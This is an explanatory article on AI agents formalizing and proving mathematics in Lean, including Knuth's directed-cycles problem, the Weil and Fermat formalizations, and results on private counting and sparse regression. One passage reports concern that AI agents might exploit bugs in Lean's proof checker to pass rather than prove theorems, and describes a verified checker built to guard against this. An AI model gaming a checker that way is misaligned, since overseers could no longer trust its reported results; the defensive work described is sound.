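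Within a day, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro had turned the footnote into a paper. According to 凤凰网, the title describes a short proof of Deligne's bound on Frobenius eigenvalues, based on an idea of Alpöge's. The central argument takes less than six pages, and its only important estimate is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which undergraduates learn. The proof doesn't need Lefschetz pencils, the theorem of Kazhdan and Margulis, or Rankin's method. The article says the paper was written without any human participation, which may be true of the writing, but the idea was Alpöge's.

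This new proof of a known theorem is worth more mathematically than a translation of the old proof into Lean, but Google's formalization is still useful. The paper's title refers to eigenvalues of the Frobenius map, so its six pages presumably assume étale cohomology and its fixed-point formula. A Lean version of the new proof would need those foundations, which are likely to be the larger part of the 1.8 million lines. Only the code for Deligne's slices and the steps after them would be out of date.

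The episode also shows that agents formalizing the classic proof of a theorem risk using a great many calls on an argument that somebody is about to simplify. Mathematicians who build libraries by hand run the same risk over years of work, but they often look for a simpler proof first because they have to write it out themselves.

### Size and speed

A formalization of 1.8 million lines is not especially long by the standards of late 2026. In September, Claude completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. 华尔街见闻's *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明* reports that the proof has about 13 million lines and more than 30,000 intermediate theorems, while *Calabi-Yau at 50* gives its length as about 14 million lines.

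The classification of finite simple groups is larger still. It lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, 16 infinite families related to geometry, and 26 exceptions. More than a hundred mathematicians wrote about 15,000 pages to prove it. 凤凰网's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) reports that dozens of agents at the company Axiom put the whole proof into Lean in 24 days, in 43.1 million lines.

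Projects by people are much smaller and slower. Georges Gonthier and colleagues spent six years formalizing the odd order theorem, an early step in the classification, in Coq, another proof assistant. They finished in 2012 with about 170,000 lines. The AI system Gauss used about 200,000 lines for the sphere-packing theorems in dimensions 8 and 24, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026).

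| Theorem | Who wrote the code | Lines | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd order theorem (2012) | Gonthier and colleagues | 170,000 (Coq) | 6 years |
| Sphere packing, dimensions 8 and 24 (2026) | Gauss | 200,000 | Not given |
| Weil conjectures (2026) | Teamwork-LEAP | 1.8 million | Not given |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (2026) | Claude | 13 million | 11 days |
| Riemann hypothesis, a new proof (2026) | Alpöge and Claude | 17 million | Not given |
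| Classification of finite simple groups (2026) | Axiom's agents | 43.1 million | 24 days |

Axiom's agents averaged 1.8 million lines a day, the length of the entire Weil formalization, for more than three weeks. Their work was about 24 times as long but not necessarily 24 times as hard, because machine-written code is often repetitive and one team may use 50 lines where another uses 5. Still, Google can't claim a record based on length alone. Even among Google's own projects, the verification of Signal that Kohli and Chaudhuri had announced three days earlier was longer.

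The ratio of code to written mathematics is more informative. Axiom's project has about 2,900 lines of Lean for each page of the original proof. At that rate, 1.8 million lines would cover around 630 pages, far more than Deligne's 35 pages and far less than the full seminar notes. That would be consistent with formalizing Deligne's proof and only the parts of étale cohomology it needs. But the estimate is crude, and the code could cover much more if it is unusually compact.

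The Fermat project also helps clarify what 金融界 means by a call. Claude produced about 6 billion output tokens for 13 million lines, or some 460 tokens per line, most of which must have gone into reasoning and failed drafts. At the same rate, Teamwork-LEAP would have produced around 830 million tokens, or nearly 29,000 for each of its 28,800 calls. A single request to a model can produce that many, but it would be a high average. This is another reason to suspect that a call was a larger unit of work, perhaps one agent's attempt at one lemma.

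### How other teams divided the work

The accounts of these other projects include the kind of detail missing for the Weil conjectures. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who led the Fermat project, at first only wanted to see how far Claude could advance it. According to 华尔街见闻, the first agents quickly proved some results but lost track of the whole as the project grew. Code from this stage makes up only about 7 percent of the finished proof, excluding boilerplate.

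The project recovered when the team adopted Prove2Me, a platform that Peng had built with collaborators at Columbia University. Like LEAP, it stores the proof as a graph of theorems with no cycles, so the agents can see what they have proved and what each open theorem still needs. It also keeps statements separate from proofs and includes a description of each theorem in ordinary language, so that agents can find and reuse one another's results. Google and Anthropic arrived at similar solutions to the same problem, which suggests that a shared record of the proof matters more than the particular set of agents.

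People gave fairly little mathematical guidance during the Fermat run, but mathematicians had done preparatory work. Kevin Buzzard's group had been working on its own formalization since 2024, and the blueprint for the first stage alone ran to 86 pages. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) notes that the published account of the Fermat project focuses on the finished code and gives less detail about how humans and AI divided the work. The available information about the Weil conjectures formalization gives even less detail about this division.

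The Poincaré project's sources are better documented. Its public code records what was adapted from other Lean libraries, including a differential geometry library by a team that was independently formalizing the same conjecture. A similar record for the Weil conjectures would show how much of the étale cohomology was the agents' own work.

Starting points can differ even within one project. For sphere packing in dimension 8, Gauss started from a blueprint and code that people had prepared, but for dimension 24 it started from the original research paper. Working from a paper is much harder for the system, because a blueprint already divides the argument into pieces that fit Lean. Other projects involve people throughout. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* mentions a theorem that two experts formalized with Numina's agent, and a result in mathematical physics for which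 one mathematician guided an AI system over ten days.

Mathematicians and engineers at Axiom organized the agents. The project had 100 milestones and drew on 715 references. The theorem's history shows why it was worth checking. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but an important case remained open until 2004, when other mathematicians settled it in a 1,221-page proof. Axiom's agents found another gap that had gone unnoticed for nearly 40 years, and they also helped produce a new result in group theory. 凤凰网 calls this the first computer-checked proof of the entire theorem.

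It would be useful to know whether Google's agents found anything similar. Deligne's proof is much shorter than the classification, and generations of students have worked through it, so an error in the main argument is very unlikely. The seminar notes are more likely to contain errors because they are long, some parts circulated for years before publication, and fewer people have read every page.

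Formalizing a proof can help mathematicians simplify it as well as find errors. When Johan Commelin's team formalized Scholze's difficult theorem, the proof needed only minor corrections, but the team simplified it along the way. de Moura says they did this without fully understanding the proof. People working in Lean can concentrate on one lemma at a time and let the computer keep track of the rest, much as agents do.

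### What outsiders can check

Fermat's Last Theorem is well suited to an outside check because its statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, and was already in Mathlib. Anthropic used a comparison program to confirm that Claude had proved exactly that statement, and the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. A reader can therefore verify the claim without reading the other 13 million lines.

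For the Weil conjectures, a reader would have to examine more, including the definition of the zeta function. The example curve would make a good test, since a correct definition must give (1 + 3t + 5t²)/((1 − t)(1 − 5t)). Étale cohomology needn't appear in the statement, even if the proof depends on it, because the fourth conjecture can be stated using only point counts and the sizes of complex numbers.

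Such a check can happen quickly when the code is available, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how Lean's users tested Alpöge's 17 million lines with con-leche, a proof checker that Breitner had just written. Unlike ordinary checkers, con-leche comes with a formal proof that it works correctly.

Breitner wrote con-leche because some Lean users had begun to worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug in the checker instead of finding a proof. During 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs, and people used them to uncover several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Breitner has not seen any agent try to exploit one unless somebody asked it to. Still, longer proofs make the concern greater, because nobody is going to read millions of lines to look for a trick. If outsiders had the Lean files for the Weil conjectures, they could run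 con-leche on them too, and would then need to read only the statement and its definitions.

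## Knuth's problem of three directed cycles

The problem starts with m³ points, each labeled with three whole numbers (i, j, k) from 0 to m − 1. Three arrows lead out of every point, one adding 1 to i, one adding 1 to j and one adding 1 to k, where adding 1 to m − 1 gives 0. The task is to divide all the arrows among three cycles, each visiting every point exactly once before returning to its start.

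Donald Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford, came across this problem while writing about such cycles for a future volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*. In *Claude's Cycles* (2026), he asks for a general solution for every m greater than 2. Jacques Aubert and Bernadette Schneider had already shown that no solution exists for m = 2.

Google listed "Knuth's Cycles Conjecture" first among the open problems it named in August 2026. But by March, other people and models had already shown that the cycles exist for every m greater than 2, so Google's agents must have contributed something else.

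### A division for m = 3

For m = 3 there are 27 points and 81 arrows. Giving one cycle all the arrows that raise i, another all those that raise j, and the last all those that raise k does not work. Writing 201 for the point (2, 0, 1), the first path goes from 000 to 100 to 200 and back to 000, so it closes after three steps and misses 24 points. A path has to change direction at the right moments, and the other two paths must be made from the arrows it leaves unused.

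The following division works and comes from a rule in Park's *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 3-torus* (2026). Each cycle runs through three lines of nine points and then returns to 000.

```
A  000 100 101 201 211 212 012 022 020
   120 220 221 021 001 002 102 112 110
   210 010 011 111 121 122 222 202 200

B  000 001 011 021 022 002 012 010 110
   120 121 101 111 112 122 102 100 200
   210 211 221 201 202 212 222 220 020

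C  000 010 020 021 121 221 222 022 122
   120 100 110 111 211 011 012 112 212
   210 220 200 201 001 101 102 202 002
```

From 000, cycle A goes to 100, B to 001 and C to 010, so together they use each of the three arrows leaving that point once. The three cycles also use each outgoing arrow once at the other 26 points.

A computer could search for such a division by trying every combination. At each point, the three arrows can be assigned to the three cycles in six ways, so for m = 3, with 27 points, there are 6²⁷, or about 10²¹, combinations. Knuth counted 4,554 valid divisions, so fewer than one combination in 10¹⁶ works. For m = 4, the number of combinations rises to about 6 × 10⁴⁹.

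Better search programs discard bad combinations early and can solve small cases in seconds, but they handle only one value of m at a time, and there are infinitely many. Knuth wanted a rule that gives the direction to take at each point for any m, along with a proof that it always works.

### Claude's rule for odd m

Knuth had a solution for m = 3 and posed the general problem in the answer to one of the book's exercises. His friend Filip Stappers found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16. This made it very likely that solutions always exist but did not reveal a pattern.

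In late February 2026 Stappers gave the problem, in Knuth's wording, to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released three weeks earlier. Stappers told it to write up each exploration in a file before starting the next. In its first explorations, Claude tried simple formulas and a brute-force search, which was too slow even for m = 3.

In the fifteenth exploration, Claude found a more useful way to picture the problem, dividing the points into m layers according to the value of i + j + k modulo m. Every arrow raises this sum by 1, so it leads from one layer to the next. Claude then found a solution for m = 4 by simulated annealing, a random search that gradually accepts fewer changes that make the result worse. More searches of this kind produced no general rule, and Claude noted "Need pure math" after the twenty-fifth exploration.

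Exploration 27 came close, producing three paths that each visited every point for every m from 3 to 9, but the paths used some of the same arrows at 3(m − 1) of the points. Claude could not resolve these conflicts. In exploration 30 it returned to its earlier solution for m = 4 and noticed that the choice in each layer depended on only one coordinate. In exploration 31 it turned this into a rule. In layer 0, for example, the first cycle raises i if j = m − 1 and raises k otherwise.

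The session had taken about an hour. Claude's program gave valid divisions for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and Stappers then confirmed that it worked for every odd m up to 101. Knuth, who had spent several weeks on the problem, opened his note about it with "Shock! Shock!"

Claude had found the rule but not proved it, and Knuth supplied the proof. Knuth also took the 11,502 cycles through all 27 points for m = 3 and tried to extend each one to larger m by a rule of the same type as Claude's. This worked for 1,012 of them at m = 5, but 16 of those failed at m = 7, which shows how successful tests can mislead. The remaining 996 work for every odd m. Combined in threes, they give exactly 760 rules like Claude's that are valid for all odd m greater than 1.

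Kim Morrison, a member of the Lean community, had formalized Knuth's proof in Lean by 4 March. According to AI Beat (2026), Mikito Iwamasa completed another Lean version, apparently also for odd m, in mid-March with help from Claude Opus 4.6. Maximilian Reitbauer found an even simpler rule for odd m by pasting text back and forth between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This rule is number 369 on Knuth's list of 760.

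The 31 explorations did not go smoothly. Stappers did not supply the mathematical idea, but he had to restart Claude after random errors, which lost some earlier results, and keep reminding it to document its work.

### Why the cycles close only at the end

Park's rule for odd m has a short proof. Let the layer number s be the remainder when i + j + k is divided by m. The table gives the coordinate that each cycle raises.

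| Layer | Condition | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | k = 0 | i | k | j |
| s = 0 | k ≠ 0 | j | k | i |
| s = 1 | k = 0 | k | i | j |
| s = 1 | k ≠ 0 | k | j | i |
| All others | None | i | j | k |

Every row contains i, j and k once, so the rule assigns each arrow exactly once. It remains to show that each of A, B and C is a single cycle rather than several shorter ones.

Each step leads to the next layer, so a path that starts in layer 0 returns there after m steps, which make up one round. In layer 0, i and k determine j, so it is enough to follow the pair (i, k) from one round to the next. There are m² such pairs. If a path goes through all of them before repeating one, it has taken m² rounds of m steps each, or m³ steps.

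In a round of A, the step from layer 1 raises k once. The m − 2 steps from the higher layers all raise i, and the step from layer 0 raises i as well if k = 0. Raising a coordinate m times changes nothing, so raising it m − 2 times is the same as lowering it by 2. A round of A therefore has the effect

(i, k) → (i − 2, k + 1), or (i − 1, k + 1) if k = 0.

After m rounds, k is back at its starting value and has been 0 exactly once. In that time i has changed by −2m + 1, which is +1 modulo m, so i takes m² rounds to return to its starting value. In the example, the lines of cycle A begin at 000, 120 and 210, where k is always 0 and i goes up by 1 from one line to the next.

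Cycle B works like the odometer of a car, a comparison that Park uses for all three:

(i, k) → (i, k + 1), or (i + 1, k + 1) if k = m − 1.

Here k counts up by 1 each round, and i moves on when k rolls over to 0. Again this takes m² rounds.

For C, the steps from the higher layers raise k by m − 2 in total, so k falls by 2. The first two steps both raise i, unless k = 0, in which case both raise j:

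(i, k) → (i + 2, k − 2), or (i, k − 2) if k = 0.

If m is odd, repeatedly subtracting 2 from k modulo m takes it through every value before it returns to the first. With m = 5, k runs through 0, 3, 1, 4, 2. Over these m rounds i rises by 2(m − 1), which is the same as falling by 2 modulo m, so i also takes every value before it repeats. This again gives m² rounds.

Each path therefore visits every point in layer 0. It also visits every point in each of the other layers. Each of these layers has m² points, and the path passes through it m² times, so if it missed one point, it would visit another twice. It would then continue the same way both times and reach the same point in layer 0 twice before visiting all the others.

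### The even case

For even m, A and B still work but C does not. Subtracting 2 from an even number gives another even number, so a path that starts with k even never reaches an odd k in layer 0. Park shows that C splits into exactly m + 2 separate loops, which makes six for m = 4.

Changing the details without changing the method would not help. Park starts from the obvious division, with all the i-arrows in one cycle and so on, and reaches the rule for odd m in five exchanges, called Kempe swaps. Each swap trades arrows between two cycles so that both still have one arrow into and one out of every point.

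Park proves that no sequence of Kempe swaps can lead from the obvious division to a solution when m is even. A rearrangement is odd or even depending on whether it takes an odd or even number of exchanges of two objects. Moving every point one step along a single cycle of m³ points takes m³ − 1 exchanges, which is odd for even m, so the three cycles of a solution have an odd total. The obvious division has an even total, and Kempe swaps never change whether the total is odd or even.

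Claude also had difficulty with the even case, finding solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8 but no way to generalize them. When Stappers asked it to continue after the success with odd m, it eventually could no longer write and run its own programs correctly. A further four-hour session produced only a program that starts from a partial pattern and searches for the rest.

On 4 March Ho Boon Suan, another friend of Knuth's, wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex had produced a rule for even m from 8 upward. Ho had tested it for every even m up to 200 and for some larger values up to 2,000, where the network has 8 billion points. The rule was much more complicated than Claude's, and Ho thought it would be hard to prove correct by hand.

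Ho then asked the newly released GPT-5.4 Pro for a proof. *A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude’s Cycles* (2026) lists the model as its author. Like Park's proof, it follows the paths from one visit to layer 0 to the next. The rule is simple in all but two layers, and the steps in those two join many short loops into three long cycles. Knuth called the 14-page paper "apparently flawless", and Ho reported making no edits to it.

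This completed the solution on 6 March, about a week after Claude's success, since the cases m = 4 and m = 6 had already been solved. Knuth wrote, "The problem for even values of m is no longer in doubt!"

Two other solutions followed in the same month. Keston Aquino-Michaels, working with GPT and Claude together, found a considerably simpler rule for even m. Park, working independently, proved the theorem for every m ≥ 3. Park's rule for even m changes only the directions in layers 0, 1 and 2. It has one version for m ≡ 4 (mod 6) and another for the other even m, with a separate solution for m = 4.

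A round of Park's even rule shifts (i, k) by the same amount except on a few lines and at a few isolated points. Park follows each path between consecutive visits to a chosen line, much as in the odd proof, which uses visits to layer 0. This leaves a finite check of how the pieces of each cycle join up.

Park also reports that "the construction has been formalized in Lean 4," a slightly weaker claim than that Lean has checked the whole proof. According to the introduction, though, the paper includes a Lean formalization alongside its proof for all m ≥ 3.

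### What Google's agents added

The agents proved that two simple rules for even m are correct. According to *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 Pro had given a complete proof for the complicated rule, but after March there was still no proof for all even m of Aquino-Michaels's simpler rule, which had been tested by computer up to m = 2,000.

A manuscript by Michael Brenner, Honghao Lin, Vahab Mirrokni and David Woodruff then introduced a second simple rule. Google's agents wrote a 46-page draft proof for Aquino-Michaels's rule, which somebody else had already found and which almost certainly worked, and a 75-page draft for the new one. It is unclear whether people or agents came up with the new rule.

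| Rule | Values of m | Proof | Lean version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's | Odd | Knuth | Morrison |
| GPT-5.3-Codex's | Even, from 8 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 14 pages | Not mentioned by Knuth |
| Park's | All, from 3 | Park | Reported by Park |
| Aquino-Michaels's | Even | Google's agents, 46 pages | Reported by Google, extent unclear |
| The new rule in Google's manuscript | Even | Google's agents, 75 pages | Reported by Google, extent unclear |

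This was a new proof of the even case of a known theorem. It did not generalize the theorem, and if Park's Lean version is complete, it was not the first complete formal proof either. "Solved Knuth's Cycles Conjecture" therefore overstates the result. The work is still useful because Knuth had asked for a general construction for a textbook, where a simple rule is better than a chaotic one.

Google credited the August results to Gemini 3.7 Flash, but Lin and colleagues say they used an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, for their research on open problems. Their system, Stellar Colosseum, later became the Long Proof pattern in /teamwork, so the proofs may well predate /teamwork, the product Google credited for them.

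Colosseum can write a proof much longer than a language model usually produces in one answer because its agents write the proof in sections. Agents first compare strategies. A separate check, called the readiness gate, determines whether one of them is definite enough to divide into sections. Another agent then writes an outline and records which sections depend on which. Agents can work on independent sections in parallel, and a reviewer checks each section before later ones may use it. If a section fails, the agents retry only that section.

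For most of these tasks, Colosseum generates 16 candidates and has critics look for errors in them. It then merges small groups of candidates, together with the criticisms, until a single version remains. Finally, a global verifier reads the assembled proof, because sections that are correct separately may use different definitions or together miss a case.

Knuth's problem is a good test of this last step. The simple rules have several exceptions at the edges of the coordinate range. The proof must show that, for every even m, these exceptions never combine to close a path early and the rules use every arrow exactly once. A mistake about a single exceptional point could split a cycle in two for some values of m but not others.

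The length of the drafts is a poor measure of how hard the mathematics was. GPT-5.4 Pro proved a much more complicated rule in 14 pages. Gemini may have found a less efficient argument, or written out separately cases that GPT-5.4 Pro treated together.

It is harder to establish what Lean checked. Google described the result as "verified in Lean with 40+ page proofs". Lin and colleagues call the two documents proof drafts and don't mention Lean in their account of Knuth's problem. The reviewers inside Colosseum are language models, so their approval is not a substitute for a check in Lean.

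Kung and colleagues call the part that LEAP formalized "a key subproblem" of Knuth's problem. Mirrokni and three others wrote the manuscript on the two simple rules, and the same four people are thanked for LEAP's written proof, so LEAP was probably translating part of one of the manuscript's proofs. Google may have completed the formalization separately, but LEAP's part alone would not justify saying that Lean had verified the whole conjecture.

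The Lean file for the full theorem would be easy to audit, because the statement needs hardly any definitions. It could look like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

/-- Raise coordinate d of the point v by 1, modulo m. -/
def bump {m : ℕ} (v : Fin 3 → ZMod m) (d : Fin 3) :
    Fin 3 → ZMod m :=
  Function.update v d (v d + 1)

theorem knuth_cycles (m : ℕ) (hm : 2 < m) :
    ∃ σ : (Fin 3 → ZMod m) → Equiv.Perm (Fin 3),
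      ∀ c : Fin 3, ∀ v w : Fin 3 → ZMod m,
        ∃ n : ℕ, (fun u => bump u (σ u c))^[n] v = w := by
  sorry
```

Here `σ` is the rule that assigns the three directions to the three cycles at each point. Because `σ u` is a permutation, no two cycles can use the same arrow. The last line requires each cycle to lead from any point v to any other point w after some number of steps n, which is possible only if the cycle is a single one through all the points. A formalization of the even case alone would have the extra assumption `Even m`, and a formalization of a subproblem would have a different conclusion, so a reader could tell from the statement how much of the problem Lean had checked.

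## The other open problems credited to /teamwork

Google announced seven solved problems in August but named only four of them, including Knuth's. Lin and colleagues give a fuller list in their paper on Stellar Colosseum, the system that became the Long Proof pattern. Besides Knuth's problem, it contains five new results:

- Prefix matrices: how accurately can an organisation publish running totals while protecting people's privacy?
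- Sparse least squares: how many variables does a fast algorithm need to predict as well as the best small set of variables?
- Vector quantization: how well can a few bits per number preserve comparisons between long lists of numbers?
- Strong coresets: how few data points can stand in for a large data set?
- Search embeddings: how long must one list of numbers be to replace a whole collection of lists?

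With Knuth's problem, that makes six. Google may have counted Knuth's two rules, or the two halves of the coreset result, as separate problems. It may also have counted a reproduction of the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, although that problem was no longer open.

The venues that Google named, FOCS and JMLR, published papers that raised some of the questions. The answers appeared as preprints in July and August 2026. Most of the questions were recent. The one about sparse least squares dates from 2021 and the one about coresets from 2025, while the results on quantization and embeddings improve on papers from May and June 2026.

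November's additions are harder to identify. Mirrokni's introduction for Google Research mentions open problems in mathematics, but the only mathematical result from that release that news reports clearly credit to /teamwork is the Weil formalization, which was not an open problem.

### Private running totals

Suppose a hospital publishes a running total of admitted patients every minute. Nobody should be able to tell from these totals whether a particular person was admitted. Differential privacy is a standard way to guarantee this. The hospital adds random noise to the totals, and a number ε sets how much one patient may affect what it publishes. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise.

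For four minutes with admissions x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄, multiplying by the prefix matrix Q gives the four totals:

```
    1 0 0 0
Q = 1 1 0 0
    1 1 1 0
    1 1 1 1
```

The hospital can choose where to add the noise by writing Q as a product AB. It computes Bx, adds noise to every entry, and multiplies the result by A. One patient changes the entries of Bx by at most ‖B‖ in total, where ‖B‖ is the largest column sum of B, ignoring minus signs. The noise has to grow in proportion. Multiplying by A then combines several noisy numbers, and the effect depends on ‖A‖, the length of the longest row of A. If the noise follows the Laplace distribution, the average squared error of the least accurate total is

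(2/ε²) · ‖A‖² · ‖B‖².

The hospital could add noise directly to each total, which means B = Q and A = I, the identity matrix. A patient admitted in the first minute affects all four totals, so ‖B‖ = 4 and the error is 32/ε². It could instead add noise to each minute's count, then sum the noisy counts, which means A = Q and B = I. This gives ‖A‖ = 2, ‖B‖ = 1 and an error of 8/ε².

A compromise is to add noise to the sums of short blocks of minutes, here x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₃ and x₃ + x₄:

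```
    1 0 0 0        1 0 0 0
A = 0 1 0 0    B = 1 1 0 0
    0 1 1 0        0 0 1 0
    0 1 0 1        0 0 1 1
```

The last row of A, for example, adds x₁ + x₂ and x₃ + x₄. Each patient now affects at most two blocks, and each total uses at most two. So ‖A‖ = √2, ‖B‖ = 2 and the error is 16/ε², twice that of the noisy counts.

The blocks are more useful over longer periods. For n = 2ᴸ minutes, the hospital can use blocks of 1, 2, 4, ..., n/2 minutes. Each minute belongs to L blocks, each total combines at most L blocks, and the error is 2L³/ε². The table compares the methods over 2²⁰ minutes, about two years. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

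| Noise goes on | Squared error, 4 minutes | Typical error, 2 years, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each total | 32/ε² | 1.5 million patients |
| Each minute's count | 8/ε² | 1,450 patients |
| Blocks of minutes | 16/ε² | 126 patients |

### A lower limit on the error

For blocks, the product ‖A‖ · ‖B‖ grows like (log n)^(3/2). The open question was whether other matrices could make it grow more slowly. These matrices may contain fractions and negative numbers that partly cancel, and B may have any number of rows. According to *Improved Error Bounds for Pure Differentially Private Continual Counting via Matrix Factorization* (July 2026), every known construction grew like (log n)^(3/2), but the best general lower bound was log n. The paper proves the (log n)^(3/2) lower bound for matrices of zeros and ones and calls the general case "elusive".

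A month later, Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff (2026), in *A Near-Optimal Lower Bound for Prefix-Matrix Factorizations*, nearly closed the gap. For some constant c > 0 and all sufficiently large n, every way of writing Q as AB satisfies

‖A‖ · ‖B‖ ≥ c · (log n)^(3/2) / (log log n)^(3/2).

The proof tests Q on blocks of every size. For a block of four, the list (½, ½, −½, −½) has Euclidean length 1. Its running totals, (½, 1, ½, 0), form a tent shape, and their squares add up to 1.5. For a block of w numbers, the squares of the running totals add up to (w² + 2)/12. Each tent returns to zero by the end of its block, so tents from different blocks of the same size don't overlap. The matrices A and B must therefore produce n/w separate tents for each size w.

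The product AB is a sum of pieces, each made from one column of A and the matching row of B. For piece k, let Nₖ be the squared length of the column and Lₖ the sum of the absolute values in the row. Hölder's inequality, a standard tool for bounding sums of products, gives

N₁^(1/3) L₁^(2/3) + N₂^(1/3) L₂^(2/3) + ... ≤ n · (‖A‖ · ‖B‖)^(2/3).

So it is enough to show that the left-hand side is large. For a given block size, pieces whose rows are concentrated on too few entries can supply at most half of what the tents require. Pieces with more widely spread rows must supply the rest, and their terms on the left must add up to at least a constant times n.

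There are log₂ n block sizes, which suggests a total of about n log n, but the same piece may contribute at several sizes. A piece contributes little to blocks much smaller than the spread of its row, and it counts as concentrated for much larger blocks, so it matters at around log log n sizes. The left-hand side is therefore at least a constant times n log n / log log n, and raising this to the power 3/2 gives the theorem.

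Others soon improved the result. Lin and colleagues shared it with Bulanek and colleagues, who had studied the same cost for algorithms that process streams of data. Bulanek's group then reduced the loss from (log log n)^(3/2) to log log n, with a proof generated entirely by another AI system, from UCLA. Bhowmik and Hasan separately removed the loss, which shows that blocks are the best possible method of this kind, up to a constant factor. Their theorem implies the one that Google's agents proved, so it also independently confirms the agents' result.

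The limit applies to methods that add Laplace noise between two matrices, and other ways of protecting privacy might avoid it. The same product appears in bounds on the memory some algorithms need to estimate medians and other quantiles of a data stream.

### Choosing a few variables

A researcher might want to predict a disease using only a few of 20,000 genes. Sparse least squares is the problem of finding a vector x with few nonzero entries that makes ‖Ax − b‖² small. Finding the best x with at most k nonzero entries is too slow in general, so practical algorithms may use more than k entries as long as they come within a small ε of the best k-entry result.

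How many more they need depends on the restricted condition number κ, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest value of ‖Ah‖² among vectors h of length 1 with a limited number of nonzero entries. A large κ means some small group of columns is almost redundant. In 2021 Axiotis and Sviridenko published an algorithm that needs about kκ entries, and conjectured that no efficient algorithm could replace κ by a smaller power of κ. Ignoring constants, for k = 10 and κ = 100 their algorithm would use around 1,000 entries, while one that needed only k√κ would use 100.

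Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff (2026), in *The Condition-Number Barrier in Sparse Least Squares*, proved the conjecture under an assumption. For every fixed γ between 0 and 1 (γ = 1 included) and every constant C ≥ 1, no randomized polynomial-time algorithm can find, with probability at least 2/3, a vector x with s nonzero entries that satisfies both

‖Ax − b‖² ≤ (best value with k entries) + ε and s ≤ C · k · κ^(1 − γ),

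where κ is measured for vectors with up to s + k nonzero entries. Before this, an example by Foster, Karloff and Thaler had shown that several standard algorithms could not beat kκ, but another algorithm might have.

The assumption is the Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis, according to which no efficient algorithm can reliably tell apart two kinds of network. In the first kind, some set of exactly k points has links that stay almost entirely inside the set. In the second, the links of every set of k points lead almost entirely outside the set. In both kinds, the weights of each point's links add up to 1.

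The proof turns a network into a least-squares problem with one unknown, xᵥ, for each point v. For each link between points u and v, with weight w, the problem has a term w(xᵤ − xᵥ)², which pulls the two values together. For each point it has a term

(√c · xᵥ − 1/√c)²,

which pulls xᵥ towards 1/c, where c is a small constant. If the network has a hidden community, its k members can all take a value near 1/c while everything else stays at 0. Hardly any links connect the two groups, so this lowers the total by about k/c. In the other kind of network, links to points with the value 0 hold the nonzero entries down, and s of them can lower the total by at most about 2s, plus a small error.

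To match the hidden community, s would have to be around k/(2c). In these problems κ is at most 1 + 2/c, so k/(2c) is roughly kκ/4. For small enough c, an algorithm limited to C · k · κ^(1 − γ) entries cannot use that many entries, so its result would reveal which kind of network it received. This would contradict the hypothesis.

The main difficulty was that the hypothesis covers only sets of exactly k points, while the algorithm may return many more. The proof divides the returned points into a part with many internal links and a remainder. If the first part had more than k points, a random choice of k of them would have too many links between them. If it has fewer, the proof adds other points to reach exactly k. The hypothesis applies in both cases and implies that the first part is too small to matter.

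The theorem depends on an unproved hypothesis, as many results about the limits of algorithms do. If somebody refuted the hypothesis, the conjecture of Axiotis and Sviridenko would be open again.

### Rounding with fewer bits

In *Pairwise-Independent Dithering for Single-Stage Hadamard Quantization*, Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff (2026) prove a theorem about vectors in general. It can be used to compress language models and to search for similar items, though Google's label, "provable LLM quantization", covers only the first use.

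A quantizer stores each of a vector's d coordinates in b bits. The version studied here mixes the coordinates, using random signs and a fast fixed transformation, then rounds them. Ordinary rounding introduces a bias, because 0.3 always becomes 0. Dithering avoids this by adding a random offset between 0 and 1 and then rounding down. The number 0.3 then becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so the result is 0.3 on average.

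In May 2026 Feng and colleagues had analysed a quantizer that uses the same offset for every coordinate. The rounding errors can then point in the same direction and add up when a program compares the stored vector with another one. To prevent this, they added a second stage that also stores the leftover error, at the cost of extra bits. Google's agents showed that the second stage is unnecessary if each coordinate i has its own offset,

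Uᵢ = V₀ + i · V₁, without the whole-number part.

With V₀ = 0.15 and V₁ = 0.4, the first four offsets are 0.55, 0.95, 0.35 and 0.75. Two random numbers determine the entire list, yet any two of the offsets are independent. That is enough, because a squared sum of errors contains products of only two errors at a time:

(e₁ + e₂ + e₃)² = e₁² + e₂² + e₃² + 2(e₁e₂ + e₁e₃ + e₂e₃).

The mixed products average to zero. If x is a vector of length 1, x̂ its stored version and y the vector to compare it with, the average squared error of the inner product ⟨y, x̂⟩ is at most

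(3π√3/2 + o(1)) · ‖y‖² / (d · 4ᵇ),

where o(1) vanishes as b grows. The constant is about 8.16, compared with 48.37 for the two-stage method. The new method also saves about 3.7 bits per coordinate compared with the earlier guarantee, so at b = 4 it needs 4 bits instead of up to 7.7. Both constants are proved upper limits, and the errors in practice may differ by less than a factor of six.

Pairwise independent offsets are a standard tool, and the change to the quantizer is tiny. Most of the remaining work was bounding the squared terms, where the errors and their weights depend on the same random signs.

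### Fewer data points, longer vectors

A strong coreset is a small selection of data points, with weights, that can replace the whole data set when an analyst looks for a line, plane or higher-dimensional subspace close to the data. The cost of a subspace F is the sum of the points' distances to F, each raised to the power p. For every subspace of dimension at most k, the coreset must satisfy

cost from the coreset = (1 ± ε) · cost from all the data.

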